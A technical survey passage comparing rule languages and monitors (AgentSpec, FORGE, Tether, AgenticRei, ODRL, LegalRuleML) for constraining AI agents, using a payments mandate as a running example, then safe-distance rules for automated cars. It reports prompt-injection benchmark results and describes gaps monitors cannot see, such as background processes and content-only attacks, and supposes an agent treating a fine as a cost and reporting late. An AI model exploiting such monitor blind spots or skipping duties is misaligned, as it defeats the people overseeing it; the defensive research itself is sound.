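A newer Amazon service may recover some of the lost analysis. AWS Greenlight, available as a preview since December 2026, drafts rules with a language model and uses automated reasoning to look for conflicts and for paths to resources outside an agent's permissions. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that teams can also see which recorded calls a proposed change would block. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says that the service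 checks every order in which an agent might call its tools, and that its rules can depend on earlier events in a task. He adds that some questions remain inconclusive, and that the analysis assumes tools report accurately what they did. The proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified", for example. It is unclear whether Greenlight can analyse any rule written in Dogwood.

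### Planned additions

Amazon plans three additions to Dogwood, according to InfoQ, including time windows tied to the clock and rules for groups of agents. The windows would allow a limit per calendar day. The group rules would cover handoffs and locks. A lock could keep two agents from paying the same invoice.

The third is liveness rules, which require something to happen eventually. A monitor cannot enforce these just by refusing actions, and AWS notes that AgentCore's temporal policies do not call tools or direct the agent. To enforce the reporting duty (clause 5), the gateway would need a way to send the report itself.

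Dogwood can already express a weaker version, which refuses a new transfer until the agent has reported the last one:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"report"::response{ eventResource: resource }
  since within 24h Action::"transfer"::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

Because of the 24-hour maximum, an agent that ignores the duty only has to wait a day before it can pay again.

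## AgentSpec, FORGE and Tether, research languages tested on running agents

Clause 4 of the mandate forbids transfers whose payee details come from an unverified document. Dogwood can check that a trusted lookup returned the same account number, but its log doesn't record which document the agent took the number from. FORGE and Tether, two research systems from 2026, track whether a document influenced an action in this way. AgentSpec, from 2025, uses a simpler form of rule. Each system's developers have measured how often its rules stop harmful actions and, for some tasks, how often they interfere with harmless ones.

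### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, start from a user who asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. The user's son is called Bob, but so might be a new colleague. Their rule makes the agent ask before it pays anyone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger fires when the agent is about to act, its surroundings have changed, or it has finished its task. The check lists conditions that must all be true, and the exclamation mark means "not". The last part sets the response, which can be to ask the user, make the model reconsider, carry out a preset action, or stop. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead, so AgentSpec suits a list of known dangers better than a mandate that has to fail closed.

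The language is small because the conditions contain the difficult logic. *is_to_family_member* is an ordinary Python function, and AgentSpec doesn't define who counts as family. Conditions can use the agent's history, so a programmer could write one called *daily_total_exceeds_5000*. But the sum, the time window and the clock would all be in Python, and an auditor reading the rule would see only the condition's name. For the approval clause (3), *user_inspection* is too weak, because the user being asked may be the person who requested the payment.

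The test of a code-writing agent used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the hand-written rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report a rate above 90%, which matches their data if one excludes two categories where the code lacked the flaw the agent had been told to include. They inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless, about one in six, and let those run. Every instruction was risky, so the test does not measure the false-alarm rate for ordinary programming.

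Without rules, a household-robot agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with rules it completed none. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. Completion of safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% without rules to 54.3% with them.

For driving, Wang and colleagues used Apollo, an automated driving system, in eight scenarios where the car had broken a traffic rule, crashed or got stuck. With the rules in force, it complied in every run. Stopping is not always safe for a car, so these rules use preset actions, such as keeping a longer distance when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away. The rules came from an earlier project that used the same scenarios, so the result shows that AgentSpec can enforce them but says little about unfamiliar roads. (Rules written by a language model,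 OpenAI's o1, prevented violations in only five of the eight.)

Checking the conditions took little time, averaging under 3 milliseconds for the code and robot agents, whose runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

### FORGE: what influenced an action

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents FORGE, a monitor that uses rules in Datalog, the logic language from which Rego descends. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results, and connects two events if the first may have influenced the second. It connects every message in a model's context to the model's output, since it can't determine which ones the model used. Superfluous connections can cause unnecessary refusals, but the rules can't account for an influence if its connection is missing.

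Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside vendor (event v3) and a secret internal file (v5), then tries to email someone outside the company (v6). The monitor has these facts:

```
UntrustedInput(v3).   SensitiveInput(v5).   ExternalSend(v6).
DependsOn(v6, v3).    DependsOn(v6, v5).
```

The policy has five rules, in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
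Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The engine derives the refusal as follows:

1. The vendor document is untrusted input, so Tainted(v3) holds.
2. The email depends on that document, so Tainted(v6) holds.
3. The internal file is sensitive, so HasSecret(v5) holds.
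4. The email depends on that file, so HasSecret(v6) holds.
5. The email goes outside the company and has both properties, so Deny(v6) holds and the monitor blocks it.

An email based only on a public document would pass, even though it uses the same tool. If the agent had first written a summary and then based the email on it, the engine would apply the second and fourth rules again. The same five rules therefore cover chains of any length.

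### Clause 4 in Datalog

The obvious translation of clause 4, denying any transfer that depends on an unverified document, would block nearly every payment. Once an agent has read one unverified invoice, everything it does depends on that invoice.

FORGE's developers avoid this problem by checking where a particular value appears. Adapted to the mandate, their approach looks like this:

```
Tainted(e) :- Document(e), not Verified(e).
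Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).

Deny(a) :- Transfer(a), Tainted(a), PayeeAccount(a, n), not Anchored(n).
Deny(a) :- Transfer(a), Tainted(a), not HasPayeeAccount(a).

Anchored(n) :- RegisterAccount(n).
Anchored(n) :- Document(d), Verified(d), Contains(d, n).
```

Suppose an unverified invoice gives an account number that is neither on the supplier register nor in any verified document. The invoice is tainted, so the transfer that depends on it is too. Because the number is also not anchored, the monitor refuses the transfer. If the invoice repeats the number on the register, the number is anchored and these rules do not block the payment. The second *Deny* rule catches transfers with no account number, which the first would miss.

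Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so a document with no verification record counts as unverified, as clause 7 requires.

The rules check only the account number, so a forged invoice could still name a different registered supplier or a higher amount. The developers' full policy therefore also checks that the user asked for this kind of action and, in most cases, for this particular target. FORGE's language also has no built-in notion of time, so the rule author would have to write the timestamp comparisons for the daily limit and the one-hour approval by hand.

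### What FORGE's refusals cost

AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. The developers ran GPT-4o on it in five rounds, each with 97 normal tasks and 949 attacked runs. In every configuration below, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Added protection | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks that took effect | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done under attack |
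|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, whole-context rules | 0.6% | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, value-by-value rules | 0.9% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The tool filter lets a model choose the permitted tools from the user's request. The whole-context rules refuse consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content, much like the obvious translation of clause 4. The benchmark scores some attacks as successful even when the monitor refused every call they needed, so the developers also counted the attacks that took effect. Under the value-by-value rules, 10 attacks took effect in 4,745 attacked runs, all in the wording of the agent's final answer, which FORGE does not check.

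Both sets of rules gave about the same security, but checking individual values nearly doubled the number of completed tasks. The agent still completed a quarter fewer normal tasks than it did without FORGE. The tool filter may be the better choice for an agent that only plans trips, but a 3% success rate for attackers is probably too high for an agent that can empty a company's account.

A monitor can also help an agent finish its work. When FORGE refuses a call, it returns the reason, and the agent can then correct its mistake. In customer-service tests with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, FORGE raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The agent still succeeded in 52 of the 68 airline trials in which FORGE refused a call. However, Gemini's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

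Two smaller tests compared agents running with and without FORGE. Without FORGE, a group of GPT-4.1 agents that studies drug side effects made 40 unapproved queries to a US government database in 15 trials. FORGE blocked all such queries, and the agents answered every question correctly with or without it. In the other test, GPT-4.1-mini leaked secret plans in all five trials when it had only a prompt telling it not to leak data, but leaked nothing with FORGE.

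The developers also wrote rules that let a coding agent publish its code only after security scans. A scan counts for an edit only if the scan depends on that edit in the graph, so a scan run before the edit doesn't count. Approvals could work the same way. If a manager approved a payment of 900 euros and the agent then changed it to 950, the approval would not count because it would not depend on the new amount.

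FORGE's rules can also call a language model. In a test with a personal assistant, one rule had a model check whether a reply to the user's manager revealed why the user was unavailable. A company could handle "legitimate business purpose" (clause 8) this way, but the verdict would then be only as reliable as the model. The developers warn that each violation the model misses is a privacy breach.

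### Tether: finding out what a command does

FORGE's email rule works because a call to *send_email* sends an email. But many coding agents have a terminal, where the command to run a script doesn't show whether the script will read a file, contact a server or do both. A rule about "transfer" also fails if a company's software pays every invoice marked "approved" in a certain file, because an agent can then pay someone by editing that file. AgentSpec's conditions check a program's source code for risky operations. Wang and colleagues call this a sufficient initial safeguard and say that tracing how data moves through the program would make it more accurate.

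*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, describes a monitor that runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system. The monitor records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to do things like open files or use the network. A proxy holds back outgoing network requests. The monitor translates the recorded activity into 11 abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and applies the rules to these. If the rules allow every action, the file changes become permanent and the requests go out. Otherwise the monitor discards them.

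Each file has a security label, and a copy takes on the label of the original. In the paper's example, a company's server inventory has the label Sensitive and a status report has the label Public. A simplified rule allows only public files to leave:

```
rule restrict_upload :
on uploadNet(src, dest)
if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public
then allow else deny
```

Here σ looks up a file's label, and ⊑ means "no more restricted than". The agent then takes three steps:

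| Step | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a Cedar rule that checks only the command must give both the same result. Dogwood can search its log for the copy, but Sistla and colleagues point out that it needs another pattern for each additional file the data passes through. A broader Dogwood rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a harmless report copied from a public template, which Tether allows.

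The agent's context also has a label, which rises when the agent reads something sensitive. Anything the agent then writes gets at least that label.

For clause 4, Tether offers a second kind of label, Trusted or Untrusted. An unverified invoice would be Untrusted, and so would any file the agent copied the invoice's account number into. The 11 actions cover files, networks and user privileges, so the company would have to add one for bank transfers. Labels apply to whole files, so one unverified account number in a file of 200 payments would make all 200 Untrusted.

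### Proofs about every possible run

Tether's rules are written in Lean, the proof checker that Cedar's developers used for their model. In the prototype, Lean also runs the rules, so the proofs apply to the rules exactly as they are run. Sistla and colleagues proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule never cancels a denial and that the order of the rules doesn't matter.

They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. The core of the argument goes step by step:

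1. At the start, the context's label is at most Sensitive, which is one level below Secret.
2. Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise that label. The new label is the higher of the old one and the label of the incoming data.
3. The rules deny reading or receiving anything labelled Secret.
4. After any allowed step, the new label is therefore the higher of two labels that are both at most Sensitive, so it is at most Sensitive too.

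The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the property holds for runs of any length. Cedar's solver compares rule sets only for single requests, but it always finds an answer. Tether may not, because it relies on a language model to find a proof or a counterexample. Lean checks what the model proposes and will reject a faulty proof.

The proofs start from the abstract actions, so they do not cover the translation from system calls. Sistla and colleagues tested this translation with randomly generated file operations, among other methods, and fixed the bugs they found.

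### A perfect score within a defined scope

The main test used recorded agent runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, which mostly covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering. For comparison, Sistla and colleagues ran the same recordings through Auto Mode, the monitor of the coding agent Claude Code, which relies on a language model (Claude Sonnet 5 in this test).

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | False alarms | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | False alarms |
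|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode given Tether's rules | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether was clearly better on the first set. On the second, Auto Mode with Tether's rules missed two attacks but raised a third as many false alarms.

The 100% applies to attacks "in scope", meaning runs in which every action happened in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether can observe and model. This excludes three groups:

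- Runs that the researchers could not replay, for instance because they could not imitate an outside service.
- Runs with background processes or database queries, whose data flows Tether does not yet follow. A stricter policy can block both, but then the agent cannot use them for ordinary work either.
- Attacks that are visible only in the content, such as a harmful change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require a judgment about content.

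A payment for goods that nobody delivered would belong to the last group, because every file and label could be in order.

The false-alarm rates may also be somewhat understated, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 were edits to protected files that the task had not called for, and a company might well want to stop those. Another 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files along with others. Tether cannot detect whether the program used a file it opened, so it treats every opened file as used. Because the runs were recordings, the test cannot show whether an agent would have found another way to finish its task after a refusal.

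Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, a monitor with that rate raises about 50 false alarms for each attack.

### True facts and intended rules

FORGE's developers state that their guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the facts are true, and the policy matches its author's intent. If an employee marks a forged invoice as verified, the Datalog version of clause 4 will accept its account number, even though the engine has applied the rule correctly.

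The AgentDojo tests included a case where the facts were right but the rules were incomplete. A user asked for the best-rated hotel in Paris within a price limit. In three attacked runs, the agent booked the most expensive hotel in the city. FORGE allowed the booking because the hotel was in the trusted catalogue and no rule checked prices or ratings.

Tether's guarantees depend on correct file labels. The test policy treats any unlisted file as Public and Trusted, so an agent could upload a payroll file missing from the list without violating any of the seven proved properties. Making Sensitive the default would be closer to clause 7, but the agent could then not send any file to an outside service until someone had marked it as safe.

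## ODRL, LegalRuleML and Rei, languages for duties and exceptions

FORGE and Tether decide whether an action may go ahead. Clauses 5 and 6 of the mandate also cover what must happen after a transfer and which authority may set a rule aside. Such rules are common in contracts and statutes, from which several formal languages borrow concepts. ODRL was designed for licences to digital content, and LegalRuleML for legal texts. Rei dates from 2003, and researchers adapted it to AI agents in June 2026.

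### What follows from a broken duty

These languages draw on deontic logic, the branch of symbolic logic most concerned with what follows from notions such as permission, prohibition and duty (*Deontic Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

A well-known puzzle in this logic concerns duties that arise only because someone has broken another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains it with a broken promise and an apology, but a late report has the same structure:

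1. The agent ought to report the transfer on time: O(*r*).
2. It ought to be that, if the agent reports on time, it files no incident notice: O(*r* → ¬*n*).
3. If the agent does not report on time, it ought to file an incident notice: ¬*r* → O(*n*).
4. The agent does not report on time: ¬*r*.

A finance department could accept all four statements, but they contradict each other in Standard Deontic Logic, the textbook system. Statements 1 and 2 imply O(¬*n*), meaning the agent ought not to file the notice, while statements 3 and 4 imply O(*n*), meaning it ought to. An axiom of the system rules out such conflicting obligations.

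Dropping the axiom doesn't help, because a single conflict then makes every act both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting statement 3 as O(¬*r* → *n*) removes the contradiction but leaves the statement with almost no content, because O(*r*) alone implies O(¬*r* → *x*) for any *x*. The duty to report would therefore also imply that, if the agent is late, it ought to empty the account.

Other solutions attach times to duties. The duty to report is in force until the deadline, and the duty to file a notice begins when the deadline passes. A payment system would therefore have to record each duty's start, deadline and state, such as "open", "fulfilled" or "violated". An ordinary condition needs no such record, because if it is false, the monitor refuses the transfer and has nothing left to track.

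### ODRL: duties as conditions of a licence

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a recommendation of W3C, the main standards body for the web. In the *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a policy contains permissions, prohibitions and duties. A duty attached to a permission is a precondition, so in one example a listener must pay five euros before playing a song. In Clause 5, however, the duty comes after the transfer. ODRL also allows free-standing obligations, but a policy's author would need extra terms to connect one to each transfer.

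If a party does not perform a duty, a "consequence" adds another one. For instance, someone who fails to delete a document must pay ten euros to a charity and still delete the document. W3C notes that the original duty can be impossible to perform once its fixed date has passed. It says software "SHOULD provide mechanisms" for late performance to count, but leaves those mechanisms to each product. A consequence can't have its own consequence, so escalation stops after one step. If the agent misses both the report and the incident notice, the policy imposes no further duty.

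ODRL resolves conflicts with one setting for the whole policy, and none of the three standard values fits clause 6. If permissions take precedence, the finance officer's waiver overrides the court's freezing order. If prohibitions take precedence, the daily limit overrides the waiver. Under the default value, any conflict voids the entire policy, including the rule about freezing orders. So the policy's author has to write the exception into the daily limit, as in Cedar.

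The recommendation also leaves much of policy evaluation unspecified. In a later draft on ODRL's semantics, W3C concedes that neither the model nor the vocabulary accurately describes how software that evaluates a policy should behave. The draft fills some of the gaps, but it counts a duty as fulfilled once a matching action has taken place, however long ago, which would cause trouble for payments. In one example, a payment made on 23 July still satisfies the duty on 3 August. Under clause 5, one old report could satisfy the duty for every later transfer, unless the rule ties each report to its own transfer. The draft's section on what the software should report back is still "pending to be written".

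### LegalRuleML: rules that hold unless something defeats them

OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) defines an XML format for the content of statutes, contracts and court decisions. Most legal rules are defeasible, meaning that their conclusion holds unless there is a reason against it. LegalRuleML also has strict rules, which have no exceptions, and "defeaters", which block a conclusion without establishing its opposite. For example, an open fraud inquiry might block the conclusion that a payment is permitted without forbidding the payment.

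This suits clause 6. In shorthand instead of XML, with "=>" for a defeasible rule and ">" for "overrides":

```
limit:   24-hour total above 5,000   => forbidden(transfer)
waiver:  waiver in force             => permitted(transfer)
freeze:  freezing order in force     => forbidden(transfer)

waiver > limit
freeze > waiver
```

A waiver alone permits an emergency payment above the limit, but if a freezing order is also in force, the payment is forbidden. The mandate's approval rule needs its own line, *approval > waiver*. Without it, the approval and waiver rules would have equal rank and would conflict over an unapproved 6,000-euro payment made under a waiver. Defeasible reasoning would then conclude neither that the payment is permitted nor that it is forbidden, and LegalRuleML does not specify what a payment gateway should do in that case.

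Authors have to rank conflicting rules themselves because no general principle always works. Lawyers often prefer the more specific rule, but a detailed local regulation might not override a general constitutional norm, according to research cited by OASIS.

LegalRuleML handles broken duties with a "suborder list", in which each duty applies only if all the earlier ones have been violated. The list "report within five minutes, otherwise file an incident notice, otherwise stop making transfers" avoids the contradiction in the puzzle because the duty to file a notice applies only once the report is late. Unlike ODRL's consequences, a suborder list can have any number of steps.

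LegalRuleML can also record competing interpretations of the same text. The company could store one version of clause 3 of the mandate in which "requester" means the agent and another in which it means the employee, link both to the original sentence, and select one for each context, though the format doesn't determine which is right. LegalRuleML also has separate dates for when a rule enters into force, when it takes effect and when it applies. In OASIS's example, statutory damages rise from 500 dollars in 2000 to 750 in 2006 and 1,000 in 2010, and the software picks the amount that applied when the offence took place. An auditor could use the same feature to find which daily limit applied to a payment made before the company changed the limit.

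These dates apply to the rule itself, though, not to the deadlines it sets. OASIS explicitly leaves out matters such as when a person has to file a tax return, so the five minutes in clause 5 would need terms from another vocabulary. The standard also does not prescribe a particular logic. Rule authors can link to the intended meaning of "obligation", for instance whether the duty requires one act within a period or continuous compliance. Two engines could therefore draw different conclusions from the same file, and the standard does not specify how either should block a payment.

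Use of LegalRuleML seems to be mostly academic. When OASIS put the specification out for review, it listed four statements of use, from an individual, Swansea University, Australia's research agency CSIRO, and a research centre in Bologna. The standard's editors include people from all three institutions.

### Rei and its authorities

*A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, by Kagal, Finin and Joshi, presented Rei as a language for buildings where the phones, laptops and printers belong to people who do not know each other. Rei has rights, prohibitions, obligations and "dispensations", which waive obligations. In the paper's example, a dispensation frees John from paying alimony once his former wife remarries.

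Because several organisations may have rules for the same device, Rei also has rules about rules, called meta-policies. One kind ranks individual rules or entire policies, so that federal policy can override state policy. Another sets a general preference between positive and negative rules. Kagal's *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0* counts both prohibitions and dispensations, which waive duties, as negative. A cautious company might choose "negative wins" so that every prohibition on a payment overrides every permission, but the same setting would let any matching dispensation cancel the duty to report.

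### Clauses 5 and 6 in AgenticRei

AgenticRei, the system in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, uses Rei rules to control an AI agent's tool calls and its messages to other agents. It represents each call or message as an agent, an action and a resource, and an engine outside the model decides whether to allow it. The engine refuses anything that no rule permits, and any internal failure also leads to a refusal.

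In simplified notation, clause 5 becomes a permission with a duty attached:

```
:NormalTransfer a deontic:Permission ;
  deontic:action :Transfer ;
  deontic:constraint :PayeeOnRegister ;
  deontic:provision :ReportTransfer .

:ReportTransfer a deontic:Obligation ;
  deontic:actor :PaymentsAgent ;
  deontic:action :SendReport ;
  deontic:obligedTo :FinanceOfficer ;
  deontic:endingConstraint :FiveMinutesAfterTransfer ;
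  deontic:sanction :NoNewTransfers .
```

The *provision* creates the duty once the agent uses the permission. The *endingConstraint* is the deadline, and the *sanction* is the penalty for missing it.

Clause 6 needs three more rules and their ranking:

```
:DailyLimit a deontic:Prohibition ;
  deontic:action :Transfer ;
  deontic:constraint :TotalAbove5000 .

:EmergencyTransfer a deontic:Permission ;
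  deontic:action :Transfer ;
  deontic:constraint :PayeeOnRegister, :OfficerWaiver ;
  deontic:provision :ReportTransfer .

:CourtFreeze a deontic:Prohibition ;
  deontic:action :Transfer ;
  deontic:constraint :FreezingOrderInForce .

# Priorities, highest first:
# CourtFreeze > EmergencyTransfer > DailyLimit > NormalTransfer
```

In the full language, each ">" is a separate *RulePriority* statement. The officer's waiver is written as a permission because a dispensation cancels only duties, and the daily limit is a prohibition. The emergency permission has to repeat the register check and the reporting duty. Otherwise a waiver would let the agent pay an unregistered supplier, or pay a registered one without reporting the payment. The rule base does not store an agent's history, so another program would have to supply the 24-hour total.

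The duty then goes through these steps:

1. At 10:00 the agent proposes a transfer, and the engine returns "permit" together with *ReportTransfer*.
2. The transfer runs. Before the agent receives the result, a component called the obligation manager registers the duty with a deadline of 10:05.
3. The agent receives the result with the text of the duty added to it.
4. If the agent sends the report, the manager can close the duty, provided it has some way to confirm this.
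5. If the duty is still open at 10:05, the manager calls an escalation function, which might alert the finance officer.

The third step shares a weakness with rules in prompts. The engine reliably creates the duty, but the model has to read the added text and act on it. In AgenticRei's own payment example, a report to the US Treasury is due within 15 days, but this deadline appears only in a comment for human readers, not in the rule. None of the published examples uses *endingConstraint* or *sanction*, so it is unclear whether the prototype would act on the two lines in the listing above.

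### A ban that covers every subclass

AgenticRei can also reason over an ontology, a formal description of which categories belong to which broader ones. One rule forbids agents from reading "protected health information". The ontology lists treatment plans and genetic test results as kinds of protected health information, so the ban covers both without naming them. If the hospital adds a new kind of record to that category, the ban applies to it immediately.

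For payments, an ontology could solve the naming problem in AuthZEN's drafts. If it lists "send_payment" and "wire_funds" as kinds of transfer, one rule covers both, but someone still has to add each name. An incomplete ontology leaves unlisted types unprotected, which is the same flaw the developers criticise in Rego and Cedar.

### Examples and latency figures, but no agents

The evidence for AgenticRei consists of a prototype, five example policies and some preliminary timings. On a single machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, of which the engine's query took less than one. The paper doesn't give the number of rules loaded, so these timings may not hold for a large company's policy. The prototype checks only the issuer's name on a credential, not the digital signature, so a forged approval with the right name would pass.

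The developers did not run an agent against these policies, so they don't know how many attacks the rules stop or how many useful tasks they prevent. They also don't know how often a model performs a duty it finds in a tool result, which is the figure that matters most for clause 5.

The payment example has a problem that even a small test might have exposed. Its only permission for payments requires treasury approval, and the default is to refuse. On its own, the policy would therefore refuse an unapproved 20-dollar payment, although the text describes a restriction on high-value transactions. The developers also argue that the policy prevents "authority creep", in which staff gradually raise the amount an agent may pay alone, because raising the threshold becomes a visible policy change. But the printed rules contain no amount. Other software labels a transaction as high-value before the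 engine sees it, and someone could change the threshold there without changing the policy. The developers acknowledge that Rei currently lacks tools for checking a rule set in advance, and that writing policies takes expertise in both governance and logic.

### Do other languages cover only permission and prohibition?

The abstract of *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* states that XACML, Rego and Cedar address only permissions and prohibitions. This is right for Cedar. Rego has no built-in concept of a duty, although a rule can return one as data. The claim is wrong as worded for XACML, since its permits can carry binding obligations. The paper's related work section mentions these obligations but says they have no "lifecycle management". That narrower claim is fair, because XACML doesn't track whether a duty is overdue or let a waiver cancel it. XACML is safer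 in one respect, because it assigns the duty to the gateway, while AgenticRei assigns it to the model.

The developers also exaggerate when they call one of their precedence examples "inexpressible" in simpler engines. The example bans the export of regulated data unless the agent has a credential from a named compliance authority. A Cedar policy could put that exception in an *unless* clause and give the same verdicts. Rei, however, states the ranking separately, so an auditor can find it and a higher authority could control it. This is more useful with more authorities, but AgenticRei does not yet have a protocol that lets a department add rules without overriding its parent company's.

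### When the agent does not perform its duty

Legal duties often rely on penalties, which work because people want to avoid them. The original Rei made a similar assumption. Kagal and colleagues let whoever owed a duty compare the effects of meeting it and not meeting it, and left the choice outside the engine. This is a poor basis for controlling a payments agent. If the agent breaks a rule, the company pays the fine, and a model that treats the fine as a cost might choose to file a report late.

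A penalty works better on a machine if it changes what the agent can do. The sanction in the listing, like Dogwood's version of this rule, blocks new transfers until the report arrives, so an agent with more invoices to pay has a practical reason to send it. A company could also require the agent to fulfill some duties in advance, as ODRL does, such as filing a draft report before the payment.

For clause 5, the simplest solution is still for the gateway to send the report itself. But if the duty is to explain to a supplier why a payment was late, the gateway lacks the facts and judgment to do so. It can only detect that the deadline has passed, stop further payments and alert someone who can write to the supplier.

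## Traffic rules for automated vehicles

A car at motorway speed cannot wait while someone decides what to do, as a payment gateway can by holding the money, because staying on course, swerving and braking can each cause a crash. AgentSpec's driving rules use preset manoeuvres for this reason. Work on formal rules for automated driving has also led to a published standard. Much of that work starts from the familiar rule of keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

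### From "safe distance" to a formula

Tort law requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns this duty into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. RSS aims to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash, given reasonable assumptions about what other drivers do. Without such assumptions, the car could not drive in traffic, because it would have to prepare for the worst from every driver. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, since a car with others on every side can't prevent all of them from hitting it.

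In the simplest case, one car follows another in a single lane. The worst that can happen is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car needs time to react and may be speeding up at that moment, and only then does it brake. A car that brakes steadily at *b* from speed *v* stops after *v*/*b* seconds. Its average speed in that time is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/2*b*. The minimum gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop, minus the distance the front car needs:

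*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car. If the result is negative, the model uses zero. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time *ρ* is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at up to *a* = 3 m/s² during that time, and the front car brakes at no more than *B* = 8 m/s². The table compares two assumptions about *b*, the rear car's guaranteed minimum braking.

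| Term | Meaning | *b* = 4 m/s² | *b* = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| *vρ* | Distance at the present speed before the rear car brakes | 15.0 m | 15.0 m |
| ½*aρ*² | Extra distance if it is accelerating | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* | Its braking distance from the new speed, 31.5 m/s | 124.0 m | 82.7 m |
| *w*²/2*B* | Braking distance of the front car (subtracted) | 56.3 m | 56.3 m |
| *d* | Minimum gap | about 83 m | about 42 m |

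Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Once their speeds are equal, the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

The formula also determines when the car has to act. If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car may accelerate by at most *a* during the response time. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the one in front. The car sets off with a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response either restores it or stops the car without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that can handle continuous motion, to confirm the result for travel along the lane.

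In heavier traffic, each nearby car puts an upper limit on the automated car's acceleration, and the automated car can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up. If it required a car to pull away from another approaching fast from behind, that duty could conflict with braking for the car ahead.

### Which numbers to assume

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *B*, but the rear car cannot determine what brakes the front car has. With the other values unchanged, the gap depends on the assumed value of *B* as follows.

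| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Gap if *b* = 4 m/s² | Gap if *b* = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 83 m | 42 m |
| 10 m/s² | 94 m | 53 m |
| No limit (it stops at once) | 139 m | 98 m |

Every entry follows from the same correct formula, which gives no basis for choosing between them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off. A high *B* covers more real situations but makes the car more defensive, to the point that in the last row it treats every moving car ahead as if it were parked. A low *B* lets traffic flow but does not cover braking harder than the model assumes. The right values also differ between dry roads and ice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set them.

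### What IEEE 2846 standardises

IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, chose to standardise the assumptions and not the formula. Its standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, describes common driving situations and lists, for each, the properties of other road users' movement that a developer must consider. In the overview by IEEE (2022), the entry for following another vehicle has a single line:

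β(*t*) ≤ β_max

The developer must therefore assume an upper limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake, which is *B* in the RSS formula. For a pedestrian who may step into the road, the assumptions include speed, change of direction and response time. The assumptions must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A company can use these assumptions with RSS or with a different safety model. In one example from the overview, a planner proposes the car's path and a separate system checks it against the assumptions, much as a monitor checks an agent's tool calls.

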